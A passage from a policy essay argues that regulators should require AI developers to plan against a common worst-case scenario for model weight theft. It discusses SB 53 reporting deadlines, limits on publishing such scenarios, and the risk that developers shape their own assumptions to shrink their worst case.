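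Without a common rule, outsiders can't compare developers' plans. In the earlier example of three thieves, a developer that planned for a criminal group committing fraud would report a loss of $10 million, while one with an identical model that planned for an intelligence service would report $600 million. The official definitions of catastrophe differ even more. A theft that led to $2 billion of damage in one incident could count as catastrophic in California, but the damage would be at most about a hundredth of OpenAI's financial threshold.

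A regulator could make the scenarios comparable by setting the same few assumptions for every developer. For example, developers might have to assume that the thief belongs to a particular RAND class, takes a complete copy, removes the model's refusals and can use every key that a stolen account can access. Each developer would then identify the most harmful set of assets that this thief could reach.

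A scenario would also help officials prepare. Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A thief with enough chips could use the model well before the 15 days were up. If officials knew that the worst case was an attack on hospital networks, they could decide in advance whom to warn and how. FAI recommends that data center operators write response plans for weight theft, and a scenario would give those plans a common starting point. The cost should be modest, because few companies train such models.

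### The case against, and a possible compromise

A published scenario could show attackers which store of weights matters most and how to reach it. In 1999, Congress restricted access to chemical plants' worst-case analyses out of a similar concern that terrorists might use them. Members of the public can read the analyses for up to ten sites a month in federal reading rooms, and emergency officials can obtain them for their work.

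The same division would suit model weights. A public summary could give the class of attacker, the type of harm and the rough size of the loss, and officials could receive a fuller version in confidence. SB 53 already exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's public records law. An office that held every developer's full scenario would be an attractive target, so even the confidential version should leave out account names and exact storage locations unless officials need them.

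Developers could also game a fixed rule. If the rule assumed the theft of one administrator's account, a developer could split that account into five, even though the same intruder could still steal all five together. But a developer that chooses its own assumptions can also make its worst case smaller. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company amended a footnote in May 2025 so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but a scenario with fixed assumptions would have shown how much harm the excluded insiders could do.

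Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments can entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, because AI changes quickly. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring developers to plan for the scenario without prescribing defences, and by revising the assumptions every year. It would also need independent testers to check, for instance, whether one stolen account gives access only to the stores the developer listed. California's voluntary auditors could do this work, but the state's criteria for approving them are not due until May 2027.
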